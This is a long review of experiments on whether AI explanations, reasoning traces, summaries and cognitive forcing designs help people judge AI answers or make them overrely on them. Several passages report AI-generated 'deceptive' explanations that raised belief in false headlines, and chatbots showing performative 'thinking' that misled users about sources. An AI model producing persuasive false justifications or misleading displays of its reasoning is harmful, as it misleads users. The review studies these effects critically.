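In the first experiment, 122 people each rated 40 answers, which came with the explanations that the models write by default. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they got between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

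To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored about 60% with all three models, while the models' own internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%. The models' explanations therefore did not convey useful information, present in their internal confidence, about which answers were likely to be wrong.

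Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences, and people prefer longer and more detailed answers, so training may favour text that is too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has answered "C", the most probable continuation may be text that supports "C", even if that choice was doubtful.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Each explanation was long, short or only the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

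People gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer. Their estimates were also higher for short explanations than for bare statements of confidence, and highest for long explanations. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. By the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference. Both scores are probably lower than in the first experiment because the models' stated confidence was arbitrary, so anyone who took it seriously was often misled.

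The researchers then looked at what would happen if the wording reflected the model's actual confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where it already did, such as "not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This result makes sense. People pay attention to the words "not sure", and the models' confidence predicts whether they are right, so matching the wording to the confidence should help. But honest wording helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was consistently honest, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to rely on the wording more or begin to ignore it.

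Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful was also not enough to find the right one, because people still had to choose among three other options. On the multiple-choice questions, the answers people gave after seeing the model's were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

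### Arguments for false headlines

The wrong explanations discussed so far concerned facts about which most people have no strong views. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used news headlines in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated how true a headline seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". The other also saw an explanation, which GPT-3, a model from 2020, generated by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because".

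About half the verdicts were wrong. The researchers call the explanations for the wrong verdicts *deceptive*, although GPT-3 was only completing the sentence it received. One fake headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. The deceptive explanation labelled the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign.

The experiment had 1,192 participants. About half judged trivia, and the main results come from the 589 who judged headlines.

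| Estimated change in belief (scale of 1 to 5) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdict caused most of the damage, and adding explanations increased it by a little under half. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, so this increase is fairly good evidence that the explanations persuaded people. The effect may be less certain than the reported probabilities suggest, since the analysis treated each person's 20 ratings as independent and used only 28 headlines.

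The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Danry and colleagues found that people moved their ratings further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 points for true headlines, but they had not planned this comparison in advance. They suggest that false claims may persuade because they are novel and emotional.

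A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change people's ratings. Suppose a reader rates a false headline 2 on a five-point scale. An honest explanation can lower her rating by one point at most, but a deceptive one can raise it by three. Readers who already lean towards the truth will therefore move less after an honest explanation, even if they find it perfectly convincing. A fair comparison would need headlines that people rated in the middle of the scale.

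Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by *logical validity*. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. The bus tour explanation is invalid because Planned Parenthood could have announced a tour without mentioning an "Abort-a-Palooza". For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations raised belief by 0.35 points less than valid ones. The version published a year later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), likewise reports that people found invalid explanations less credible, and it recommends teaching logical reasoning.

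The evidence for that recommendation is mixed. Deceptive explanations of true headlines aim to lower belief, so if invalid explanations were generally less persuasive, they should have lowered it less. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower when the explanation was invalid, though this could be chance. The researchers also did not teach anyone logic. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will not discover that a valid argument starts from false facts.

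The researchers mislabelled one of their own trivia items. They counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and they labelled as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange. The mistake does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows how easily a plausible explanation can get past people who are trying to check it.

### Twenty volunteers who did better

Explanations from language models can also improve people's answers. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer how much one member of an online community trusts another. "Trust" here means the ratings that members give each other, not trust in AI. If Ann trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, that might indicate something about how much Ann would trust Carla.

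Twenty volunteers with basic mathematical knowledge answered 12 questions. Each question appeared once without help and once with step-by-step reasoning from one of three language models. Wang and colleagues report that the explanations raised accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. The accuracy figure is probably a relative increase, because with 240 answers in each condition, no whole number of extra correct answers equals 28.97 percentage points. The gain in percentage points would then be smaller.

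Several features of the study could have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. People saw every question twice, so they may have improved just from the repetition. The best models in the paper chose the right level of trust for only about 67% of the pairs in this community, but Wang and colleagues do not report separately how people did when the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. The group was also small, and the paper gives no statistical test for the difference.

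Still, explanations might help here for two good reasons. The volunteers could see the relevant ratings in the question, so they could compare each step with the data. The researchers also hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading. Volunteers therefore couldn't accept the answer and skip the rest, as they could with a usual justification, and had to follow the explanation far enough to draw a conclusion if they wanted to use it.

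### When a justification helps

Whether justifications help overall depends first on how often the chatbot is right. One can estimate this dependence from the acceptance rates for Theta, assuming people would behave the same way with a more accurate chatbot.

| Share of questions people would answer correctly | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right 50% of the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
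| Chatbot is right 90% of the time | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

With the weaker chatbot, links alone are the best choice. With the better one, explanations help more, because people reject fewer right answers. Adding explanations to bare answers would raise accuracy from 63% to 72%, even though people would accept slightly more wrong answers. But accepting every answer from the better chatbot would give 90% accuracy. The gain would come mostly from people deferring more, as in the early tests with AI that was much better than its users.

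People need something to check an answer against to find errors, as the verification account predicts. This can be a linked page, a contradiction in the text, or data in the question itself. These take different amounts of effort to use. People did not open a link three quarters of the time. A contradiction was already in the text they were reading, but most people still missed or disregarded it.

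It is less clear how much the reader's knowledge helps. In Steyvers's experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the models' answers. In Danry's, people who reported more knowledge about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of that research, says that people who were confident in their knowledge were sometimes more easily influenced.

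These results concern people's perceived rather than actual knowledge. None of the experiments compared specialists with lay people, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people could not answer. A historian of the Olympics could presumably reject a wrong claim about Paris without a link. For non-specialists, being able to check a particular step may matter more than feeling familiar with the subject.

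A loan officer can check an applicant's file to see whether she still owes a debt that the model mentions. If the model adds that people with that much debt rarely repay, the claim sounds just as factual, but the officer can't check it against the file.

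## Does seeing the model's reasoning, whole or summarised, improve judgement?

A chatbot's justification usually gives only reasons for its answer. A reasoning trace could give the loan officer more information, because it may also contain doubts, rejected alternatives and intermediate results. If the trace behind a refusal includes a note that the file doesn't show whether a debt is still open, she knows what to look up. This helps only if the note appears on her screen and she notices it in a long text.

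### What users get to see

Anthropic and OpenAI usually show summaries instead of full reasoning traces, and Palod and colleagues write that Google seems to do the same. In ChatGPT, the reasoning text is typically behind a drop-down menu, according to Fernandes and colleagues, so users who don't open it see only the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 makes its traces available. Accounts of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models differ. Palod and colleagues say that users see commentary rather than the real trace, but Fernandes and colleagues chose the smaller of these models because it exposes the complete trace. OpenAI's instructions for developers support the second account.

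A summary is a partial explanation, and an example from Palod and colleagues shows what it can leave out. The problem is to find the area under x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. DeepSeek-R1 simplified this by using the facts that x² cos x is the same for x and −x, and that 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ) and 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. The exponential therefore cancels, leaving the area under x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2.

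In the trace, the model states the shortcut, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", derives it, and then works through the remaining integral line by line. GPT-4o-mini's summary mentions the shortcut and then gives the result "After performing the necessary calculations". The answer was right, but if the model had made a mistake in those calculations, readers could not have found it from the summary.

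### Ten logic problems

Fernandes and colleagues compared AI answers shown alone, with full reasoning traces, and with summaries of the reasoning. Their 559 participants, all in the United States, each answered ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admission tests. One problem asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to send the AI at least one message about each problem before giving their own answer. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

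| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Pleasantness (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who saw summaries of the reasoning scored no better than people who saw only answers, and people who saw full traces scored clearly worse. The researchers had predicted that either kind of reasoning would raise scores. Both kinds made people trust the AI more. The summary group took the longest, an average of 59 minutes compared with 43 for the answer-only group, but they spent part of the extra time answering additional questions about the reasoning.

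All three groups estimated that they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated the most because its members solved fewer problems and did not notice, so the overestimates don't show that traces make people think more highly of themselves.

Seeing full traces or summaries also didn't help people recognise which of their answers were wrong. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher confidence rating 59% of the time with the model's answers alone, 56% with full traces and 59% with summaries. Guessing would give 50%. People who said that they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they use AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (correlation 0.18).

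The full-trace group's low score is hard to interpret because this group differed from the others in the model used as well as the length of the text. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the full traces and GPT-5 for the other two groups. They tried to match the models' accuracy by choosing problems so that each model had solved five of them.

That may not have been enough, because participants talked to live models, which can answer the same question differently a second time. If GPT-5 is the better reasoner and failed some of the chosen problems by bad luck, it would have solved more than five during the experiment and given its users an advantage.

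People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, while the summary appeared with the answer. The researchers added the button to give people time to think for themselves, and argue that it should have raised scores, if anything. But it could have lowered them if some people never pressed it and misread the conclusion of a long trace.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither problem, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer straight away. It is good evidence that summaries raise trust without improving scores on problems like these.

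Participants' comments suggest why the traces didn't help. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took the AI's answers, and only 21% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%. One in ten people in the full-trace group found the traces a burden. Some in effect asked for a summary, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down".

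### Pleasant reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues also examined how the reasoning might lead people to overestimate their scores. They used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable, here either trust or pleasantness. The questionnaire called pleasantness "hedonic quality" and asked how interesting, exciting and novel the interaction was.

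The calculation multiplies two links, both in standard deviations. Full traces raised pleasantness by 0.45, and each unit of pleasantness went with 0.15 more overestimation among people with the same level of trust:

*effect through pleasantness = 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

This is about 0.14 of a problem out of ten, or a fifth of the difference between the full-trace and answer-only groups. The figure for summaries was almost the same. The effect through trust was smaller and not significant once the analysis included pleasantness. The researchers conclude that people take an enjoyable, fluent exchange as a sign that they have done well, which would fit Nguyen's account of how a feeling of clarity can mislead.

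This idea is interesting, but its support is weak. People rated the interaction after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. Trust and pleasantness were also closely related (a correlation of 0.65), so their effects are hard to separate. Trust did have a small effect when the researchers analysed it alone.

Neither the summary group's overestimate nor its members' estimates of their own scores were significantly higher than the answer-only group's. If enjoying the interaction strongly influenced how well people thought they had done, the two groups that enjoyed it more should have given noticeably higher estimates.

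### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A loan officer may know things that are not in the file, such as that the applicant has just found a better-paid job. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether reading the AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

Their 752 participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the true hiring decision depended on a weighted sum:

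*score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit*

Suppose the company hires anyone who scores more than 11.1, the total for a candidate with three 3s. A candidate with 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit scores 10.3, so the company should reject her. An AI that sees only the two 4s will probably recommend hiring her.

Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made a first decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, first or final. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the other 20, only the participants saw it, and the researchers told them that the AI had not.

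One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second read a brief piece of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third read a longer text with three lines of reasoning that all led to the recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, personality fit unknown | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, personality fit known to participants | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
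| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In all three groups, people rightly agreed with the AI less often when they knew the personality rating. But among those who saw the AI's reasoning, agreement fell less, and knowing the rating improved their accuracy less. This happened even though everyone knew which factor the AI had left out, had the missing information in front of them and had already made their own decision.

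The effect was small. Agreement rose by four percentage points, which is less than one decision in 20, and people shown the extensive reasoning still gained more than four fifths as much from the extra fact as people shown no reasoning. But with 752 participants making 20 decisions in each phase, the rise in agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The smaller gains don't necessarily mean worse decisions, because a gain also shrinks when people start out more accurate. Chen and colleagues write that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so this better starting point probably explains some of the shrinkage. The rise in agreement in the second phase (which the researchers call "trust", though it is reliance) is therefore more direct evidence that seeing the reasoning leads people to use their own knowledge less.

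Length made no clear difference. That result is better evidence on this point than the comparison between GPT-5's summaries and another model's traces, because the longer and brief texts both came from the same Gemini reasoning. But the researchers had edited that reasoning into a streamlined version and cut the brief text from it, so neither text was a raw trace. A raw trace, with false starts and open doubts, might have made people more cautious, but this experiment didn't test that.

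### Problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who would have to depend on the explanation, so they recruited high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. These participants knew enough to follow an explanation but would seldom be able to solve the problem themselves.

Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments for and against the answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments, so they were not accounts of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers. The last two columns of the table show values calculated from the published acceptance rates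 using the signal detection formulas.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

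In the paper, people who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. According to the paper's abstract, both traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers regardless of whether they were correct, but that is true only of the one-sided arguments.

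In the table, every format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though the abstract also says that only arguments for and against an answer did. Traces helped about as much as these two-sided arguments, and summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none, although the introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust".

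The results section contains no significance tests, and most of the differences are too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each group, the increase in sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.26, even if all judgements are independent. The increase with two-sided arguments is no more certain. The clearest result is that traces raised acceptance of right answers, by about 2.2 standard errors, but this is one of many possible comparisons. The experiment does not establish whether traces mislead people or help them.

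### Who finds a trace helpful?

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly:

| | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
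| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best when they saw only the answer, while those who could not solve the problem did best with the full reasoning trace. If this pattern is real, reasoning helps people who have no solution of their own but distracts people who already have one. However, few participants claimed to know a solution, so the first column is based on very little data. Its 61.5% could represent as few as 8 correct judgements out of 13.

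After judging each answer, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The arguments scored highest even though they had no connection to the original reasoning, and the traces, which recorded that reasoning, scored lowest. Levy and colleagues found that people have trouble seeing how the sentences in a trace depend on one another, so a tidy argument may be easier to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

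People accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (67% correct, against 56%). A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since a model's reasoning is more likely to ramble when the problem is hard for it.

However, people rated the reasoning after they had judged the answer. Someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong may well call its reasoning unhelpful, so we can't conclude from the figures that finding a trace helpful made people less careful.

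### Arguments for and against

Two-sided arguments are appealing because they also give the reasons against the answer. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which an editor weighs a reviewer's arguments for and against a paper.

The comparison assumes that the arguments against an answer identify real faults. In the example about the area under a curve, the answer was right, but the text warned that someone might misapply the shortcut or get the wrong sign in one of the integrals. The model had made neither error. A model that must always produce objections will object to right answers too, and a reader who can't do the maths can't tell real faults from imaginary ones.

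The results fit this worry. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, compared with one-sided arguments. In signal detection terms, people became noticeably stricter about accepting answers (from −0.42 to −0.19) but only slightly better at telling right from wrong (from 0.44 to 0.54). The groups were too small to be certain of either change.

Greater strictness can still be worthwhile, depending on how often the system errs. If it is right half the time, then for every 100 answers, people shown two-sided arguments accept about 5.5 fewer wrong answers and reject about three more right ones than people shown one-sided arguments. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave in the same way, they accept only about one fewer wrong answer and reject nearly six more right ones. Two-sided arguments would then be worthwhile only if accepting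 a wrong answer were at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

### Visible mistakes and confident wording

A reasoning trace can expose a mistake, but a mistake in the reasoning doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to six simple factual questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. They prepared two versions of the reasoning for each question, one correct and one with an error. For example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

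The researchers also varied whether the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt or neither. These statements were unrelated to how reliable the reasoning was.

| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in own decision (out of 7) | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| AI said it was sure | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
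| AI said nothing about confidence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| AI said it was unsure | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

People reacted to mistakes in the reasoning, and several described checking its steps. One wrote that it "kept making logical errors which made me distrust" it. But whether the closing sentence was confident or doubtful affected people at least as much as whether the reasoning was correct or flawed, even though the closing sentence was unrelated to the reasoning's quality. This matches what Steyvers and colleagues found when they varied how sure a model sounded.

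The experiment can't show whether visible reasoning protects people from wrong answers, because the answers were right and only the reasoning was flawed. Someone who noticed that Miami isn't in California, but accepted the answer because they knew the city isn't on the West Coast, judged correctly. People who rejected right answers because of bad reasoning showed underreliance, the opposite error to accepting wrong answers. The experiment also can't support the paper's claim that flawed reasoning lowered trust below the level with no reasoning, because every participant saw the reasoning or could open it.

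Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only when people asked for it. But each format had only 22 or 23 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The question matters in practice because drop-down menus let users choose whether to read the reasoning.

### Thinking as good manners

Some chatbots also display short statements of intent while preparing a reply, such as an aim to be supportive and non-judgemental. These may appear under the heading "thinking", but they don't describe steps towards an answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of these statements on 234 people who each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that troubled them.

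One group saw "thinking" about empathy and emotional support for five seconds before the reply, and another saw "thinking" about expert knowledge. A third saw only the reply. The researchers generated the "thinking" with a separate prompt and used the same prompt for the advice in all three groups.

| | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (out of 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
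| Competence (out of 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Understanding and trust (out of 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |

People found the chatbot warmer when its thinking mentioned emotional support, and felt more understood and more trusting when it mentioned expertise. According to the paper's introduction, mentioning expertise also made the chatbot seem competent, but this claim is based on participants' comments, and the differences in rated competence were not significant.

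Some people took the display literally. One commented that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The text contained only a promise of reliable knowledge, and the chatbot had consulted no sources to write it. Like the empty reasons in the nutrition app, the text gave no grounds for believing the advice.

One participant in the emotional-support group liked the chatbot for "deliberating my circumstances". Other participants called the sympathy fake or patronising, and some were disappointed when ordinary advice followed the caring thoughts. The group shown no thinking also had no five-second display before each reply, so part of the effect may have come from the impression that the chatbot was taking its time. Cox and colleagues measured impressions, not whether people followed bad advice, so their study is better evidence of why visible thinking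 appeals to users than of whether it improves their judgement.

### Why the studies disagree

The main disagreement concerns the benefit of reading more of the reasoning. It appears to have harmed performance in one experiment, made people neglect what they knew in another and, if anything, helped them in a third. These experiments put their readers in different positions:

| | What readers could contribute | What happened when they saw reasoning |
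|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their own solution to a logic problem | Full traces: fewer problems solved. Summaries: no change |
| Chen and colleagues | A decisive fact that the AI lacked | More agreement with the AI, less benefit from the fact |
| Palod and colleagues | Usually very little | More right answers accepted, about as many wrong ones |

Seeing the model's reasoning may therefore do harm by displacing the reader's own thinking. People shown only the AI's answers solved more logic problems than the AI had, so they were contributing something, and a long trace could have made them less inclined to. Someone who can't begin to solve a physics problem has less thinking of their own to displace, and may at least notice when a trace goes in circles. The results by familiarity are consistent with this, but too limited to be strong evidence on their own.

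More mundane explanations are also possible. The logic problems involved a change of model, and the apparent benefit for the physics and maths problems could be chance. The tasks also differed: people in one study produced their own answer, while people in another only accepted or rejected the AI's. Reading a trace may help people notice that someone else's solution is doubtful, even if it is a poor way to solve the problem themselves.

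The studies also differ on how useful people find full traces. On the logic problems, people rated the traces 79 out of 100 for usefulness, slightly above the summaries, while on the exam problems people found them the least helpful format. One study asked about solving the problem, and the other about understanding how the AI had reached its answer. A trace full of equations is also much harder for a high school graduate to follow than one about Voltaire.

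The findings on summaries conflict less. Summaries did not clearly improve judgement in either study that compared them with answers alone, and in the larger study they raised trust. The length of the reasoning seems to matter less than whether it is shown at all, at least once someone has edited it into a readable form.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing one model's answer alone, its full trace or a summary to people who can solve the problems and people who can't. If displacement is the cause, the same trace should improve the judgement of a trainee who has only the file and worsen that of an experienced loan officer who has met the applicant.

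## Which explanation designs reduce overreliance?

A loan officer usually sees a scoring tool's recommendation and its reasons together, so she can accept the recommendation without reading the reasons. Cognitive forcing makes that harder, for example by asking for her own decision first or by hiding the recommendation until she asks to see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to slow themselves down before they commit to an answer.

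In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI explanations. They agree with the competence account that people rarely examine each explanation. If so, better explanations won't help much until something makes people engage with them.

### Three ways to slow people down

In the experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random had a 10% chance of picking the right ingredient to remove and a 1% chance of getting both choices right.

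A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace in each meal. It recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one, so people could catch the error by looking at the photograph.

With a simple explanation, people immediately saw the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with estimates of how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour. Some also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation later:

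- *On demand*: people saw it only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: people gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- *Wait*: for 30 seconds, people saw only a message that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
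| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Gave the AI's whole wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on the whole answer fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people still did worse with forcing than with no AI. Simple explanations cut the share who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%, and forcing made up for less than half of that loss.

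Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. When it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with forcing, as estimated from the averages. This five-point drop is a rough estimate and may be due to chance, but it would explain why catching more of the AI's errors hardly raised overall accuracy.

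The experiment can't show which forcing design is best, because the three did not differ significantly from one another. Each participant used only two designs and saw three wrong suggestions with each. The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results come from people who were paying at least some attention.

### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

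The average ratings only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the forcing designs slightly below simple explanations for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task no more difficult.

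The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. One possible explanation is that effective designs are unpleasant. Another is that people who caught the AI's mistakes trusted it less because of them, whichever design they used. That lower trust would be a sensible response to a faulty system, and a designer shouldn't try to raise it.

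Users' dislike of a design matters more outside an experiment, where they can stop using the tool. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says consumers typically abandon systems that make them think, even when the thinking improves their decisions. He suggests that professionals in medicine and law may be more willing to put up with the interruptions.

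### People who enjoy thinking

*Need for cognition* is a personality trait, defined as how much someone enjoys and seeks out mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into high and low halves. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High: simple explanation | High: forcing | Low: simple explanation | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
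| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people with a high need for cognition. These people already did better at the task, getting both choices right on 44% of all questions compared with 23% for the others, so forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

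The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Both halves got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the high half improved significantly at getting both choices right, but that doesn't show that the two halves' gains differ. Going by the published standard errors, the gains of nine and three points differ by about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.

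Enjoying thinking did not protect people from bad advice either. With simple explanations, the half of participants with a higher need for cognition chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than the other half, partly because the other half made more mistakes of their own. Their trust was also lower with forcing (3.56) than with simple explanations (3.89), while the other half's trust was 3.93 with both.

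Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a lower need for cognition, who are less inclined to think hard, might accept stricter designs and benefit from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also identifies need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users of AI advice.

### Leaving a gap on purpose

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which showed people part of the AI's solution and left them to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines. In the other, 210 people corrected text. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation,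 and least when they saw a complete solution.

Suppose a tool gives the length of the shortest route between two towns as 12 kilometres but shows only the first seven. A driver who wants to use the route has to find the other five herself, and if no roads complete the route in that distance, she learns that the figure is wrong. If the tool shows the whole route, she can check the figure in a few seconds by adding up the distances.

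Complete solutions may have done better because they made answers easier to check. If explanations help in this way, as in the maze studies, a whole route should help more than part of one. The result is therefore weak evidence that leaving out part of the solution made people think. Partial solutions may have helped only through the part they showed, since that part still gave people more information than no explanation.

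Still, the gap in the driver's route is less dangerous than the one in the refused applicant's letter. The driver can see that the route stops halfway, can't use it until she finds the rest, and has a map to find it with. The applicant saw a finished sentence that she could act on immediately, so she had no cue to look for more. If the lender had written "Three things counted against you, and the largest was your debt", she would have known there were two others to ask about.

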